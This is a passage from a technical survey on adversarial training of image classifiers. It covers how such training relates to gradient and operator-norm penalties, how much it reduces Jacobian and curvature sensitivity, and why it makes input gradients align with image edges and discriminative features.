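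To test the approximation, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained many copies of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Some trained on an equal mix of clean and attacked images, and others on clean images with the matching gradient penalty. As ε varied, the two methods produced nearly identical curves for gradient norm, clean accuracy and vulnerability. Training with seven-step PGD gave similar curves, although PGD is not limited to first-order effects. The test attacks were small, at 0.5% of the pixel range, or just over one brightness level out of 255. The agreement is weaker evidence for commonly used perturbation sizes such as 8/255, where curvature can have a larger effect.

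The penalty also applies only at the training images, so the network may respond more strongly to new clean images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradient norms stayed much higher on test images than on training images, even after PGD training.

### PGD as a power method

Unlike the loss gradient, which is the slope of a single number, the Jacobian describes how all the scores respond to changes in the input. Roth and colleagues connect adversarial training to the Jacobian by comparing PGD with the power method, a standard way to find the direction that a matrix stretches most.

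The power method multiplies a direction by the matrix, then by its transpose, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. In the toy model, the Jacobian has rows (3, 0) and (0, −4). The starting direction, an equal step in both pixels (0.71, 0.71), gives score changes of (2.12, −2.83). The transpose turns these back into a pixel direction, (6.36, 11.31), which rescales to (0.49, 0.87). Each round turns the direction further toward the second pixel. After five rounds the direction is (0.06, 1.00), and the stretch has risen from 3.54 to almost exactly 4, the largest singular value.

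PGD performs much the same operations. A forward pass computes the scores at the current perturbed input, and a backward pass multiplies a direction in score space by the transpose of the Jacobian. The match is closest when the attack tries to push the scores as far as possible from their clean values. If the network f is linear throughout the allowed region, a perturbation δ changes the scores by exactly Jδ, where J is the Jacobian at the clean input. The largest possible change is then

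max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖_q = ε · ‖J‖ₚ,q

The operator norm ‖J‖ₚ,q is the largest score change that an input change of size 1 can cause, where p is the norm that limits the input change and q is the norm that measures the score change. When both norms are L2, it is the largest singular value of J. When both are L∞, it is the largest L1 norm of any logit gradient, so the dual norm appears again. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) uses the same link to motivate a penalty with p = 2 and q = ∞.

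Roth and colleagues prove that adversarial training with this attack is equivalent to training with a penalty on the operator norm at each data point. Their objective keeps the ordinary clean loss and adds the attack's loss with a chosen weight. The equivalence requires that:

- no perturbation within the budget switches any ReLU unit on or off, so the network stays in one linear region;
- the attack maximises a norm of the change in the logits, with p and q each equal to 1, 2 or ∞;
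- the attack's step size tends to infinity.

The step size can be infinite because the projection always brings the perturbation back inside the budget. In that limit, the perturbation after each step depends only on the new direction. With ordinary step sizes, it also depends on the previous position, so PGD is not exactly the power method.

The penalty applies only at the data, which is useful because a good classifier must change its scores sharply somewhere between the classes. Multiplying the largest singular values of all the weight matrices gives a limit on sensitivity that holds everywhere, but this limit can be far too loose, and enforcing it may make the network smooth where no images lie. In the networks that Roth and colleagues trained, adversarial training lowered the singular values at clean images, in line with the theorem, and penalising the operator norm directly gave similar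 robustness. They also use the comparison with the power method to explain why one-step training often fails, since a single round of the method may find the wrong direction.

### When the conditions fail

Most adversarial training uses cross-entropy, which does not meet the condition on the attack's loss. Its direction in score space is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. In the toy model this always points away from class A and towards class B, so the best L2 perturbation lies along (−3, −4), and taking more steps does not turn it towards the second pixel. With a budget of 0.2, this perturbation makes both scores 1.44. A perturbation of the same size along the second pixel changes the scores more in total, but A still scores higher, at 1.8 to B's 1.6.

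The operator norm still limits the loss gradient, because the gradient is the Jacobian's transpose times that probability error. In L2 terms,

‖∇ₓL‖ ≤ ‖J‖ · ‖probabilities − correct answer‖

For the toy model, the limit is 4 × 0.38 = 1.52, and the actual gradient norm is 1.34. Lowering the operator norm therefore lowers the limit on the gradient norm for a given set of probabilities. The reverse does not hold, since a very confident model can have a tiny loss gradient even when its Jacobian is large.

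*Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025) found the same distinction outside image classification. Neural operators are networks that learn to map one function to another, such as a physical system's starting state to its later state. For attacks that increased the squared error, the damage tracked the first-order growth of that error more closely than it tracked the operator norm, especially when the perturbations were kept small. The operator norm measures the largest possible change in the output, but that change may not be the one that increases the error.

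Real networks also don't meet the requirement of a single linear region. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, developed a method that finds every point where a straight line through input space enters a new linear region, and applied it to lines from clean images to their FGSM versions. These lines crossed many regions, typically more than lines of the same length in random directions. The gradient along them differed from the gradient at the clean image by more than 250% on average.

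Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that the linear explanation of adversarial examples is wrong. This is hard to reconcile with the close match that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found between gradient penalties and adversarial training. The results may differ partly because Simon-Gabriel and colleagues compared averages over whole networks under very small attacks. An average gradient norm can predict how vulnerable a network is even if the gradient at one image poorly predicts the loss some distance away.

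The approximation is much better in adversarially trained networks. Sotoudeh and Thakur found up to five times fewer linear regions along the same lines in input space in robustly trained networks. Roth and colleagues found that such a network's clean Jacobian predicted its response well for perturbations up to the maximum size used in training, even in the attack's direction. The equivalence with the operator-norm penalty therefore holds approximately across that range, even where some ReLU units switch and the theorem's exact condition fails. Adversarial training also enlarged the linear regions around real images, but not around random points far from the data. It thus seems to create some of the local linearity that the theory assumes, so the theory describes the trained network better than it describes the early stages of training.

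### Reading sensitive directions from the activation pattern

Within one linear region, the weights and the activation pattern (which ReLU units are on) fully determine the Jacobian, so it should be possible to find the sensitive directions without running an attack. Johnson and Rim (2026) tested a way to do this on MNIST in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*.

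Their method rewrites each ReLU layer as the removal of a single direction. If z is the list of values entering the layer and v is a vector of length 1 along the negative part of z, then

ReLU(z) = z − v·(v·z)

For z = (2, −1, −3), the vector v is (0, −1, −3)/√10. The formula subtracts (0, −1, −3) from z and leaves (2, 0, 0), which is the ReLU's output. Multiplying v by the transposed weights of the layer and all earlier layers gives one direction in pixel space for each ReLU layer. This calculation uses only the weights and the values from an ordinary forward pass on the clean image. The formula is exact at that image, but with v held fixed it only approximates the response to small changes in the image.

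Johnson and Rim's convolutional network, which takes 784-pixel images, had seven such directions after they rewrote its pooling layers as ReLU layers. They attacked the network with AutoAttack, limiting each perturbation's L2 norm to 10% of the image's, and succeeded on 28.01% of test images. When they removed the part of each perturbation that lay along the seven directions, the success rate fell to 9.20%. Removing the part along seven random directions left it at 25.42%.

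This is good evidence that the perturbations depend heavily on the seven directions, but it may overstate how much of the harm comes from them. Seven random directions hold on average less than 1% of a perturbation's squared length, yet removing them still cancelled about a tenth of the successful attacks. Many perturbations must have only just crossed the decision boundary, so making them shorter could explain part of the larger drop seen when the seven directions were removed. Those seven directions were also fairly weak attacks on their own. Moving images along them, up to three times as far as AutoAttack was allowed to go, succeeded on only 7.79% of images, compared with 1.88% for random directions.

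A more direct test is to train a network against these directions and measure whether it becomes robust. Johnson and Rim used the same expansion to calculate how the ReLU layers affect the scores, and penalised effects large enough to change the prediction. Their training never computes a gradient with respect to the input. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack, with the perturbation budget as a fraction of the image's L2 length.

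| Relative L2 budget | Standard training | Householder penalty | 3-step PGD training | 40-step PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 99.10% | 99.20% | 99.17% | 99.16% |
| 0.020 | 98.63% | 98.97% | 98.96% | 99.02% |
| 0.100 | 71.47% | 88.47% | 92.75% | 93.69% |
| 0.150 | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |

At a budget of 0.100, Johnson and Rim's penalty achieves about three quarters of the improvement that 40-step PGD training does, using only information from clean images. This result is more informative than the ones they emphasise, where their method matches 40-step PGD training at budgets up to 0.012 and three-step training up to 0.020. The standard network loses less than one point of accuracy at those smaller budgets, so there is little robustness to gain.

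The remaining gap is consistent with the limits of a description based on the clean activation pattern. When a perturbation switches a ReLU off, the Jacobian loses that unit's contribution, which is its effect on the scores times its sensitivity to each pixel. One switch may matter little, but a larger perturbation can cause many, and PGD recomputes its direction as they happen. The Householder directions also do not depend on the label, so they show which changes the network is sensitive to, but not which would cause an error. Against L∞ attacks, whose perturbations can be much larger in L2 norm, PGD training gave higher accuracy than the penalty at every budget tested. At an L∞ budget of 0.1, the penalty gave 70.05% accuracy and 40-step PGD training 88.67%. Johnson and Rim ran all these tests on MNIST and do not claim that the approximation would work as well on higher-resolution images.

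## How much sensitivity to small changes falls

When the architecture stays the same, adversarial training reduces a network's sensitivity to small input changes by a factor of about 2.5 to more than 100. Differences in dataset and perturbation budget explain part of this range. The measure used also affects the result, because the loss gradient, the Jacobian and the curvature can shrink by different amounts even within one network.

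### How confidence hides sensitivity

The loss gradient combines how strongly the scores respond to the input with how far the predicted probabilities are from the correct answer. For an input with correct class y and scores s, the cross-entropy loss is

L = −s_y + log Σₖ exp(sₖ)

Raising the score of a wrong class j increases the loss at a rate of pⱼ, the probability that the model assigns to that class. Raising the correct class's score changes the loss at a rate of p_y − 1, which is negative. Together these rates form the probability error, p − e, where e is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. The chain rule then gives

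∇ₓL = Jᵀ(p − e) = Σ over j ≠ y of pⱼ·(∇sⱼ − ∇s_y)

The second form holds because the wrong classes' probabilities add up to 1 − p_y. With only two classes, A (correct) and B, the size of the gradient is

‖∇ₓL‖ = (1 − p_A)·‖∇s_A − ∇s_B‖

For the toy model this is 0.269 × 5 = 1.34, as before. In *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss*, Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi (2018) conclude from this split that a penalty on the loss gradient restrains the scores in only one direction, that of the probability error.

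The table shows how far confidence can hide a large Jacobian, using three invented two-class networks that all classify the same image correctly.

| | Confident network | Less confident, smaller gap gradient | Less confident, same loss gradient as the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score gap | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Probability of the wrong class | 0.0003 | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| Gradient of the score gap (L2) | 50 | 5 | 0.14 |
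| Loss gradient (L2) | 0.017 | 0.60 | 0.017 |
| Linearised distance (L2) | 0.16 | 0.40 | 14 |

The first network resembles a standard one and the second an adversarially trained one, which is usually less confident. The second network's score gap is ten times less sensitive and its linearised distance is 2.5 times longer, but its loss gradient is about 35 times larger. A network with a score gap of 2 would need a gap gradient about 355 times smaller than the first network's to match its loss gradient. If we compare loss gradients on images that both kinds of network classify correctly, adversarial training can therefore seem to reduce the Jacobian less than it does, or even to increase it.

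Confident mistakes have the opposite effect, because the network's probability error is close to 1 and the loss gradient is almost as large as the gradient of the score gap. If the first network in the table were confidently wrong on 6% of images, and the score gap had the same gradient on every image, those mistakes would account for more than 99% of the network's average loss gradient.

The same effect probably explains why, in *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022), a standard ResNet-18's average gradient norm was more than ten times larger on test images than on training images. Such networks classify their training images correctly and with near certainty, so the probability error on those images is close to zero. An average loss gradient is hard to interpret without knowing which images it covers and how many of them the network gets wrong.

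### Gradients and Jacobians with the architecture fixed

*Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* measures sensitivity on CIFAR-100 test images by the average L2 gradient norm, which was 19.66 for a standard ResNet-18 and 7.99 for an adversarially trained one, a 2.5-fold reduction. The adversarial training used three PGD steps and a small L2 budget of 0.1. Clean accuracy fell only slightly, from 77.42% to 76.96%.

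Finlay and colleagues found reductions of similar size with an even weaker form of adversarial training, a single gradient step with an L2 budget of 0.01. They recorded the largest value over the CIFAR-10 test set instead of the average. In a ResNeXt-34 convolutional network, the largest loss gradient norm fell from 85.21 to 32.13 and the largest Jacobian norm from 13.70 to 5.22. Clean error also fell slightly, from 4.07% to 3.58%. The median distance to a successful L2 attack rose from 0.09 to 0.30, a little more than expected from the fall in either norm.

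In one study, researchers concluded that adversarial training alone reduces the Jacobian norm by at most a factor of three. When they also penalized the largest loss gradient in each batch and added a layer that limits the size of the scores, the norm fell to 1.32, about a tenth of the standard network's.

Sensitivity can fall by more than a factor of three. In the same experiments, a ResNet-34's sensitivity fell by a factor of four, from 11.67 to 2.91. Training also used a fiftieth of the L2 perturbation budget of 0.5 that is usual for CIFAR-10, so stronger training could well have a larger effect.

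The Jacobian in these figures also appears to be for the softmax probabilities, since the numbers would be impossible for the logits. The absolute errors in the probabilities sum to at most 2, so a loss gradient can never exceed twice the largest logit gradient, but here the largest loss gradient is more than six times the reported Jacobian norm. When a network is very confident, its probabilities barely change, so their Jacobian understates sensitivity much as the loss gradient does.

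Maximum sensitivity can also fall by a different factor from average sensitivity. In one network trained with the extra penalty, Finlay and colleagues found that the average loss gradient was 3.3 times smaller than in the standard network and the largest was nine times smaller. The median attack distance was five times longer.

The reductions are much larger when sensitivity is measured over a neighbourhood of the clean image. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measures the local Lipschitz constant, which is the largest change in a model's outputs per unit of distance anywhere within the perturbation budget. It estimates this maximum for each test image with a ten-step search similar to PGD, and the table shows the averages.

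| Dataset | L∞ budget | Standard | Adversarially trained | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, smaller network | 0.1 | 67.3 | 8.8 | 7.6× |
| MNIST, larger network | 0.1 | 23.1 | 6.1 | 3.8× |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 0.031 | 149.8 | 16.5 | 9.1× |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 425.7 | 26.2 | 16× |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 32,229 | 288 | 112× |

These figures cannot be compared directly with the 2.5-fold fall in the gradient norm, because the budgets were larger and the search can find steep places near the image even if the slope at the image itself is gentle. The constant also depends on the scale of the scores, which can change without changing the model's decisions.

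Results for TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, show that the constant can track robustness only loosely. TRADES trains on the clean loss plus a penalty, weighted by β, on the difference between the network's predictions for clean and perturbed images. On CIFAR-10, raising β from 1 to 6 cut the constant from 28.0 to 13.1, while clean accuracy changed by only half a percentage point and accuracy under PGD rose from 43.7% to 48.6%. On Restricted ImageNet, TRADES with β = 1 had a constant of 2,145, more than seven times that of ordinary adversarial training, but its accuracy under PGD was only about two percentage points lower.

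The direction of the change is much more consistent than its size. *RobustBench* (2020), the paper behind the leaderboard, compares CIFAR-10 models from different research groups, all with the WideResNet-28-10 architecture. At every layer, the standard model had a higher local Lipschitz constant than any of the robust models. Two robust models were closer to the standard one than the rest were, possibly because they use the Swish activation function instead of ReLU.

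### The Jacobian near a clean image

Roth and colleagues trained seven-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and found that adversarial training lowered the Jacobian's singular values. Their L2 budget for adversarial training was 1.75, which is about 3% of an image's L2 norm after they scaled each image to have zero mean and unit variance. Clean accuracy was 93.5% for the standard network and 83.6% for the adversarially trained one.

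To obtain the Jacobian at each of 200 test images, they froze every ReLU unit in the state it took for that image, passed many slightly perturbed copies of the image through the network, and fitted a linear map from inputs to outputs. They mostly used the outputs of the last hidden layer.

Lower accuracy does not explain the smaller singular values. Roth and colleagues also trained a network with a penalty on the largest singular value of each weight matrix, which restrains the network everywhere, not specifically near the data. Its clean accuracy, 81.5%, was even lower than the adversarially trained network's, but its Jacobian's singular values were almost the same as the standard network's. The last hidden layer still passes through a final weight matrix, which could amplify or shrink the differences. But the adversarially trained network is more robust, so the final weights probably don't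 undo the effect.

The Jacobian's large singular values matter most because attacks exploit them. In every trained network, adversarial perturbations aligned strongly with the input directions the Jacobian stretches most.

Roth and colleagues also compared the hidden layer's output with the Jacobian's linear prediction at increasing distances from the image. The adversarially trained network stayed close to the prediction up to about the perturbation size used in training, while the standard network departed from it at much smaller distances.

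In the standard network, the Jacobian's largest singular value became large as the input moved away from the clean image, but in the adversarially trained network it stayed low. The Jacobian at the clean image therefore doesn't capture all of the standard network's sensitivity, which helps explain why measurements over a neighbourhood can show larger reductions in sensitivity than measurements at a single point.

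Roth and colleagues added noise to each starting point and counted how many ReLU units stayed in the same state. They found that adversarial training enlarges the linear regions only around real images. A sensitivity test that used random noise as its clean input would therefore miss the effect.

### Curvature

Curvature can fall by much more than the gradient. In the ResNet-18 comparison on CIFAR-100, *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* replaces the ReLU units with softplus, a close smooth approximation, so that second derivatives exist everywhere. The table shows averages over the test images. The last row is the Hessian norm relative to the gradient norm, which indicates how quickly the gradient changes relative to its size.

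| | Standard | Adversarially trained | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 19.66 | 7.99 | 2.5× |
| Hessian norm | 6,062 | 501 | 12× |
| Relative curvature | 271 | 64 | 4.2× |

Part of the reason is that the Hessian depends on the square of the Jacobian:

∇²L = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J + Σᵢ (pᵢ − eᵢ)·∇²sᵢ

The first term comes from the softmax and the loss, and it exists even when the scores are linear in the input. Halving the Jacobian divides this term by four if the probabilities stay the same. The second term comes from curvature in the scores, weighted by the probability error. The toy model has only the first term, so its curvature is 0.731 × 0.269 × 5² ≈ 4.9.

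Relative curvature also removes much of the distortion caused by confidence. For two classes whose scores are linear in the input, let p be the probability of the correct class and g the gradient norm of the difference between the scores. The Hessian norm is p(1 − p)g² and the gradient norm is (1 − p)g. Dividing the first by the second gives p·g, which removes the factor 1 − p that makes a confident network look insensitive.

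This may be why the standard network's relative curvature differed by only about 2.5% between training and test images, although its gradient and Hessian norms differed more than tenfold. It also suggests that the 4.2-fold fall in relative curvature reflects the change in the Jacobian better than the 2.5-fold fall in the loss gradient does. The argument is only approximate for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and for networks whose scores don't change linearly with the input.

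Curvature at a single point does not reliably predict how the model behaves further away. If a relative curvature of 64 stayed constant, the gradient could change by its own length within a distance of 0.016, well inside the training budget of 0.1. This seems to conflict with the nearly linear behaviour that Roth and colleagues found, but the two experiments used different datasets and budgets. The softplus units also bend sharply within very narrow zones, so high curvature at one point may not extend far.

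Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring how the gradient changes over a finite step. They took a standard ResNet-18 and trained it for 20 more epochs on CIFAR-10 images perturbed by DeepFool. The two networks share their architecture and starting weights, so comparing them isolates the effect of training on adversarial examples better than comparing networks trained from scratch. They computed all 3,072 eigenvalues of the Hessian at 100 test images. Only a few eigenvalues were large in the standard network, and the extra training greatly reduced the curvature. They found the same on SVHN.

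The eigenvalues appear only in a plot, without averages. The additional training cut the gap between the model's accuracy under single-step FGSM and under 20-step PGD from almost 38 points to 4.1 (61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD). Recomputing the gradient at every step helps an attacker little when the gradient hardly changes within the perturbation budget.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also derived how curvature affects the distance to an error. Let c be the amount by which the loss must rise before the prediction changes, ‖g‖ the gradient norm and ν the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. If the loss is locally quadratic and the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature, the smallest L2 perturbation that changes the prediction has length

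r = (‖g‖/ν)·(√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

With c and ‖g‖ both equal to 1, the distance approaches 1 as the curvature approaches zero. It falls to 0.5 at a curvature of 4 and to 0.25 at a curvature of 24. Two networks with identical losses and gradients at a clean image can therefore differ fourfold in how far an attacker must move the image.

The condition on the gradient's direction nearly holds after adversarial training. Over 1,000 test images, the average cosine similarity between the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature rose from 0.43 to 0.90. Two random directions would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. In the toy model, whose scores do not bend, the similarity is exactly 1. We would expect such a rise if adversarial training had removed most of the bending in the scores and left mainly the curvature of the softmax.

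### Four training losses on one architecture

Networks that score the same on these measures of overall sensitivity could still respond to different changes. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026), in *Beyond Activation Alignment*, looked for such differences in ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10. They trained ten models with a standard loss and five with each of three adversarial losses: ordinary PGD, TRADES, and MART, which gives more weight to images that the model misclassifies.

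They studied slight, smooth warps of an image and kept 32 directions of warping. For each class and each group of models, they used the Jacobian of the last hidden layer to calculate the average squared response in these directions. They then subtracted one group's result from another's to find the warps that one group was much more sensitive to.

They then applied those warps to new test images and to models that had not been used to choose them, with average displacements of half a pixel and one pixel. They measured how much the margin between the correct class's score and those of competing classes dropped. The separation in the table shows, in score units, how well this drop distinguished the two groups, and a value near zero means that it did not.

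| Groups compared | Separation |
|---|---|
| Standard and PGD | 0.99 |
| Standard and TRADES | 1.22 |
| Standard and MART | 1.14 |
| PGD and TRADES | 0.28 |
| TRADES and MART | 0.22 |
| PGD and MART | −0.01 |

Switching from standard to adversarial training affected this measure about as much as changing the architecture did. In a parallel experiment, the same method gave a separation of 1.10 between standard ResNet-18 models and small vision transformers. The warps differ from the pixel perturbations used in training, which suggests that adversarial training also affects how models respond to changes it doesn't directly target.

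However, the standard and adversarial models differed in more than their loss. The standard models trained for up to 200 epochs instead of 110, with a different learning-rate schedule and with label smoothing, which itself affects the scores. The method also does not distinguish a general fall in sensitivity from a shift in sensitivity towards different deformations, so the values near 1 could reflect either.

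The three adversarial groups are a fairer comparison, because they shared the same L∞ budget of 8/255, number of attack steps, optimiser and schedule. The chosen warps separated PGD from TRADES and TRADES from MART only slightly, but still better than the control warps did, including warps chosen at random. The loss alone can therefore change what a network is sensitive to, but it does not always do so, at least for these deformations, since PGD and MART were indistinguishable.

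## Where the gradients point

Adversarial training changes the pattern of the input gradient as well as its size. Tsipras and colleagues plotted loss gradients as images for networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a simplified ImageNet. The standard networks' gradients looked like noise, while those of the adversarially trained networks followed the edges and other recognisable parts of the object, which researchers call perceptually aligned gradients. Tsipras and colleagues only clipped extreme values and rescaled the rest for display, whereas getting a recognisable image from a standard network usually takes extra processing, such as averaging the gradients of many noisy copies of the input.

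They then ran PGD on test images with budgets much larger than those used in training. Attacks on standard networks produced noisy versions of the original image, while attacks on adversarially trained networks often produced images that looked like another class. Their explanation is that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore changes that people also ignore, so it has to rely on features that people can see. They described these experiments as exploratory, and a handful of pictures isn't enough to tell how large the effect is or whether it holds for most images.

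### Alignment with the image

Etmann and colleagues measured how closely the gradient resembles the image itself. If g is the gradient of the predicted class's score, the alignment is

alignment(x) = |x·g| / ‖g‖

The alignment equals the length of the image, treated as a list of pixel values, times the absolute cosine of the angle between the image and the gradient. Dividing by the gradient's length, ‖g‖, removes the effect of its size, so a network can't improve its alignment just by becoming less sensitive.

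For a linear classifier that predicts one class when x·w is positive and the other when it is negative, alignment equals the distance to the decision boundary. The linearised distance is exact for this classifier and equals |x·w| / ‖w‖. This is also the alignment, because the gradient of the score is w. For a given image x, the distance is greatest when w points in the same direction as x or in the opposite direction.

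Adding a constant to the score breaks this equality. In the toy model, the gap between the scores is 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2. At x = (0.6, 0.3), the alignment of the gap's gradient is (1.8 + 1.2)/5 = 0.6, but the distance to the boundary is only 0.2. The difference comes from the constant, which lowers the distance by 2/5 = 0.4. Changing the constant from −2 to −1 would double the distance to 0.4 and leave the alignment at 0.6.

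Deep networks have such constants, called biases, in most layers. Etmann and colleagues proved that each score s of a ReLU network splits into two parts:

s(x) = x·∇s(x) + Σₖ bₖ · ∂s/∂bₖ

The sum runs over all the biases bₖ. In a network without biases, doubling every pixel value doubles every score, and the linearised distance equals the alignment of the gap's gradient. With biases, the relationship becomes an upper bound:

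linearised distance ≤ alignment of the gap's gradient + |β| / ‖g_gap‖

Here g_gap is the gradient of the gap between the predicted class and its nearest rival, and β is the biases' total contribution to that gap. Non-linearity weakens the connection further, because β and the gradient both change whenever the input crosses into a new linear region. People usually look at the gradient of the predicted class alone, and using it in place of the gap's gradient adds another error term that grows with the angle between the two gradients.

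To test the connection, Etmann and colleagues trained networks of varying robustness on MNIST and ImageNet, using a gradient penalty instead of adversarial training. On ImageNet, the median alignment rose steadily with the median distance to the boundary, seemingly more than proportionally. The alignment term's share of the upper bound also grew, from below 55% to almost 85%, so the more robust networks behaved more like the simple linear classifier.

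On MNIST, alignment rose at first and then levelled off. The part of the score gap that depends on x·g made up nearly all of the gap until the median linearised distance reached about 2.4, and then its share quickly fell below half. The networks were then getting more of their margin from the biases, as the toy model does when its constant changes. The distance kept growing, but its link to alignment weakened, so alignment stayed roughly level.

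The connection is less useful for individual images. On MNIST, images with higher alignment were also further from the decision boundary, but on ImageNet alignment and distance had no visible correlation. For the ImageNet networks, x·g was positive about as often as negative, so the median alignment mainly measured how widely the values of x·g were spread. A well-aligned gradient on one photograph is therefore not evidence that the network is hard to fool on that photograph.

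### Gradients and edges

Tsipras and colleagues' pictures suggest comparing the gradient specifically with the edges in the image. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues did this for Swin-B transformers on 10,000 ImageNet validation images. To find the edges, they measured how quickly brightness changes horizontally and vertically at each pixel, squared the two values and added them. They turned the gradient into a saliency map by taking its largest absolute value across the three colour channels at each pixel. They then correlated the logarithms of the two maps within each image and averaged the correlations across images.

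| Swin-B training | Correlation of edges with class-score gradient | Correlation of edges with loss gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | −0.45 | −0.44 |
| Adversarial | +0.56 | +0.57 |

The standard network's gradients tend to be largest in flat regions of the image, while the adversarially trained network's tend to be largest along edges. The gap between the two networks' correlations is more than six times the standard deviation across images, which is about 0.15.

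The correlation's change in sign is separate from the fall in gradient norm, because dividing a gradient by 100 subtracts the same constant from the logarithm at every pixel and leaves the correlation unchanged. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues think the figures understate the relationship, because the edge map includes outlines of irrelevant background objects. The measure also ignores the gradient's sign, so it shows where the network is sensitive but not whether a brighter or darker pixel would raise the score.

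### Whether large gradients mark the pixels that matter

A gradient can look like the object without marking the pixels that the network needs. People often use saliency maps to explain predictions, on the assumption that pixels with large gradients matter more. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested this assumption with a procedure called DiffROAR:

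1. Train a network and rank the pixels of every image by the size of the predicted class's score gradient.
2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top k% of pixels in each image, and another that keeps only the bottom k%. Set all other pixels to zero.
3. Train a new network with the same architecture on each copy, and measure its accuracy on test images masked in the same way.
4. Subtract the accuracy for the bottom pixels from the accuracy for the top pixels.

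A positive result means the pixels with large gradients carry more information about the class, and a random ranking would score zero on average. Retraining is necessary because the original network was not trained on images with most of their pixels missing, and might fail on them for that reason alone. When Shah and colleagues skipped retraining, the results were inconsistent across architectures.

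For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, DiffROAR was negative whenever the copies kept less than about 40% of the pixels, meaning that new networks learned more from the pixels with the smallest gradients than from those with the largest. This fits the negative edge correlation, since flat regions probably carry less information about an object than its outline does. However, the two experiments used different architectures.

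Standard training did less badly in small fully connected networks. Large gradients marked the more informative pixels on SVHN, while on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, the ranking was about as good as a random one. Adversarially trained networks had positive scores on all four datasets, and larger training budgets raised the scores. On SVHN, with 10% of pixels kept, they scored roughly 10 to 30 points higher than the standard network. Using the loss gradient to rank pixels gave similar results for the ResNets.

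DiffROAR assumes that the new networks use the same features as the original one, which Shah and colleagues acknowledge as its main limitation. The pattern of missing pixels could also reveal the class. If a network's largest gradients trace the outline of a monkey, the kept pixels show that outline whatever their values are, so the scores may partly reflect what the mask's shape reveals.

### BlockMNIST and feature leakage

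Shah and colleagues built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew which pixels matter. Each image consists of two square blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains the same pattern of lines in every image. The digit appears in the top or bottom block at random.

Standard and adversarially trained networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the line pattern changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the standard networks' gradients highlighted both the digit and the line pattern, while the adversarially trained networks' gradients highlighted only the digit. The results were the same with other pairs of digits and with all ten.

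Shah and colleagues call the standard networks' behaviour feature leakage, meaning that the gradient for one image also highlights places where the digit appears in other images. They tested this by training networks on a version of the data with the digit always on top. The standard networks' gradients then highlighted only the digit, so the line pattern alone did not cause the leakage.

A smaller example shows why adversarial training could prevent leakage. Each input is a list of ten numbers. One of the first five is +1 or −1, and that number is the label. The other nine are zero. A classifier that adds the first five numbers is always right, and its gradient is 1 for all five, since changing any of them changes the sum by the same amount. For a slightly noisy, more general version of this dataset, Shah and colleagues proved that an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer can have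 the largest possible margin and still have equally large gradients at every position where the signal could appear.

An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.35 can defeat the adding classifier by shifting all five numbers towards the wrong label, which turns a sum of 1 into 1 − 5 × 0.35 = −0.75. A network can resist by ignoring the part of each number between −0.35 and 0.35, which takes two ReLU units per number. The attack then reduces the signal's contribution from 0.65 to 0.30, and shifting the other four numbers has no effect. On the clean input, this network's gradient is 1 at the signal and zero everywhere else. Shah and colleagues trained networks on this dataset with the same budget, and the networks' gradients highlighted the signal.

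The leaked gradients are correct derivatives, since drawing part of a digit over the line pattern could change a standard network's scores. But they are misleading as explanations, because someone looking at the saliency map would conclude that the network had used the line pattern to make its prediction.

### Robustness off the data manifold

The BlockMNIST results suggest that adversarial training removes sensitivity to changes that carry no information about the class. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) generalise this idea in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* They assume that natural images lie on a surface, the data manifold, with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixels. A small change along the surface turns one plausible image into another, while a change perpendicular to it adds something that natural images don't contain, such as pixel noise. They argue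 that robust networks have recognisable gradients because they are less sensitive to changes off the manifold than to changes along it.

For very small changes, the link between sensitivity and gradients is exact. Random noise with standard deviation σ changes a score with gradient g by a mean square of σ²‖g‖². The part of the noise that points off the manifold contributes σ²‖g_off‖², where g_off is the part of the gradient that points off the manifold. The off-manifold share of the sensitivity is therefore

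‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖²

which is also the off-manifold share of the gradient's squared length. If natural two-pixel images varied only in their first pixel, the toy model's gap gradient, (3, 4), would have an off-manifold share of 16/25, or 64%. Reducing its second entry to 1 would lower the share to 10%. But this equivalence says the same thing in two ways, so the explanation depends on why robust training would reduce sensitivity off the manifold in particular.

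Srinivas and colleagues argue that robust training lowers clean accuracy less when it mainly reduces a model's off-manifold gradients. A penalty on the squared gradient norm has an on-manifold part and an off-manifold part. Reducing the on-manifold part makes it harder for the model to tell real images apart, but reducing the off-manifold part need not affect its predictions on real images. They expect other kinds of robust training to behave similarly but do not prove it.

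They also ask what gradients the best possible classifier would have. A Bayes-optimal classifier knows the exact probability of every image within each class. When all classes are equally common, the gradient of its log-probability for class y is

∇log p(y|x) = ∇log p(x|y) − Σⱼ p(j|x) · ∇log p(x|j)

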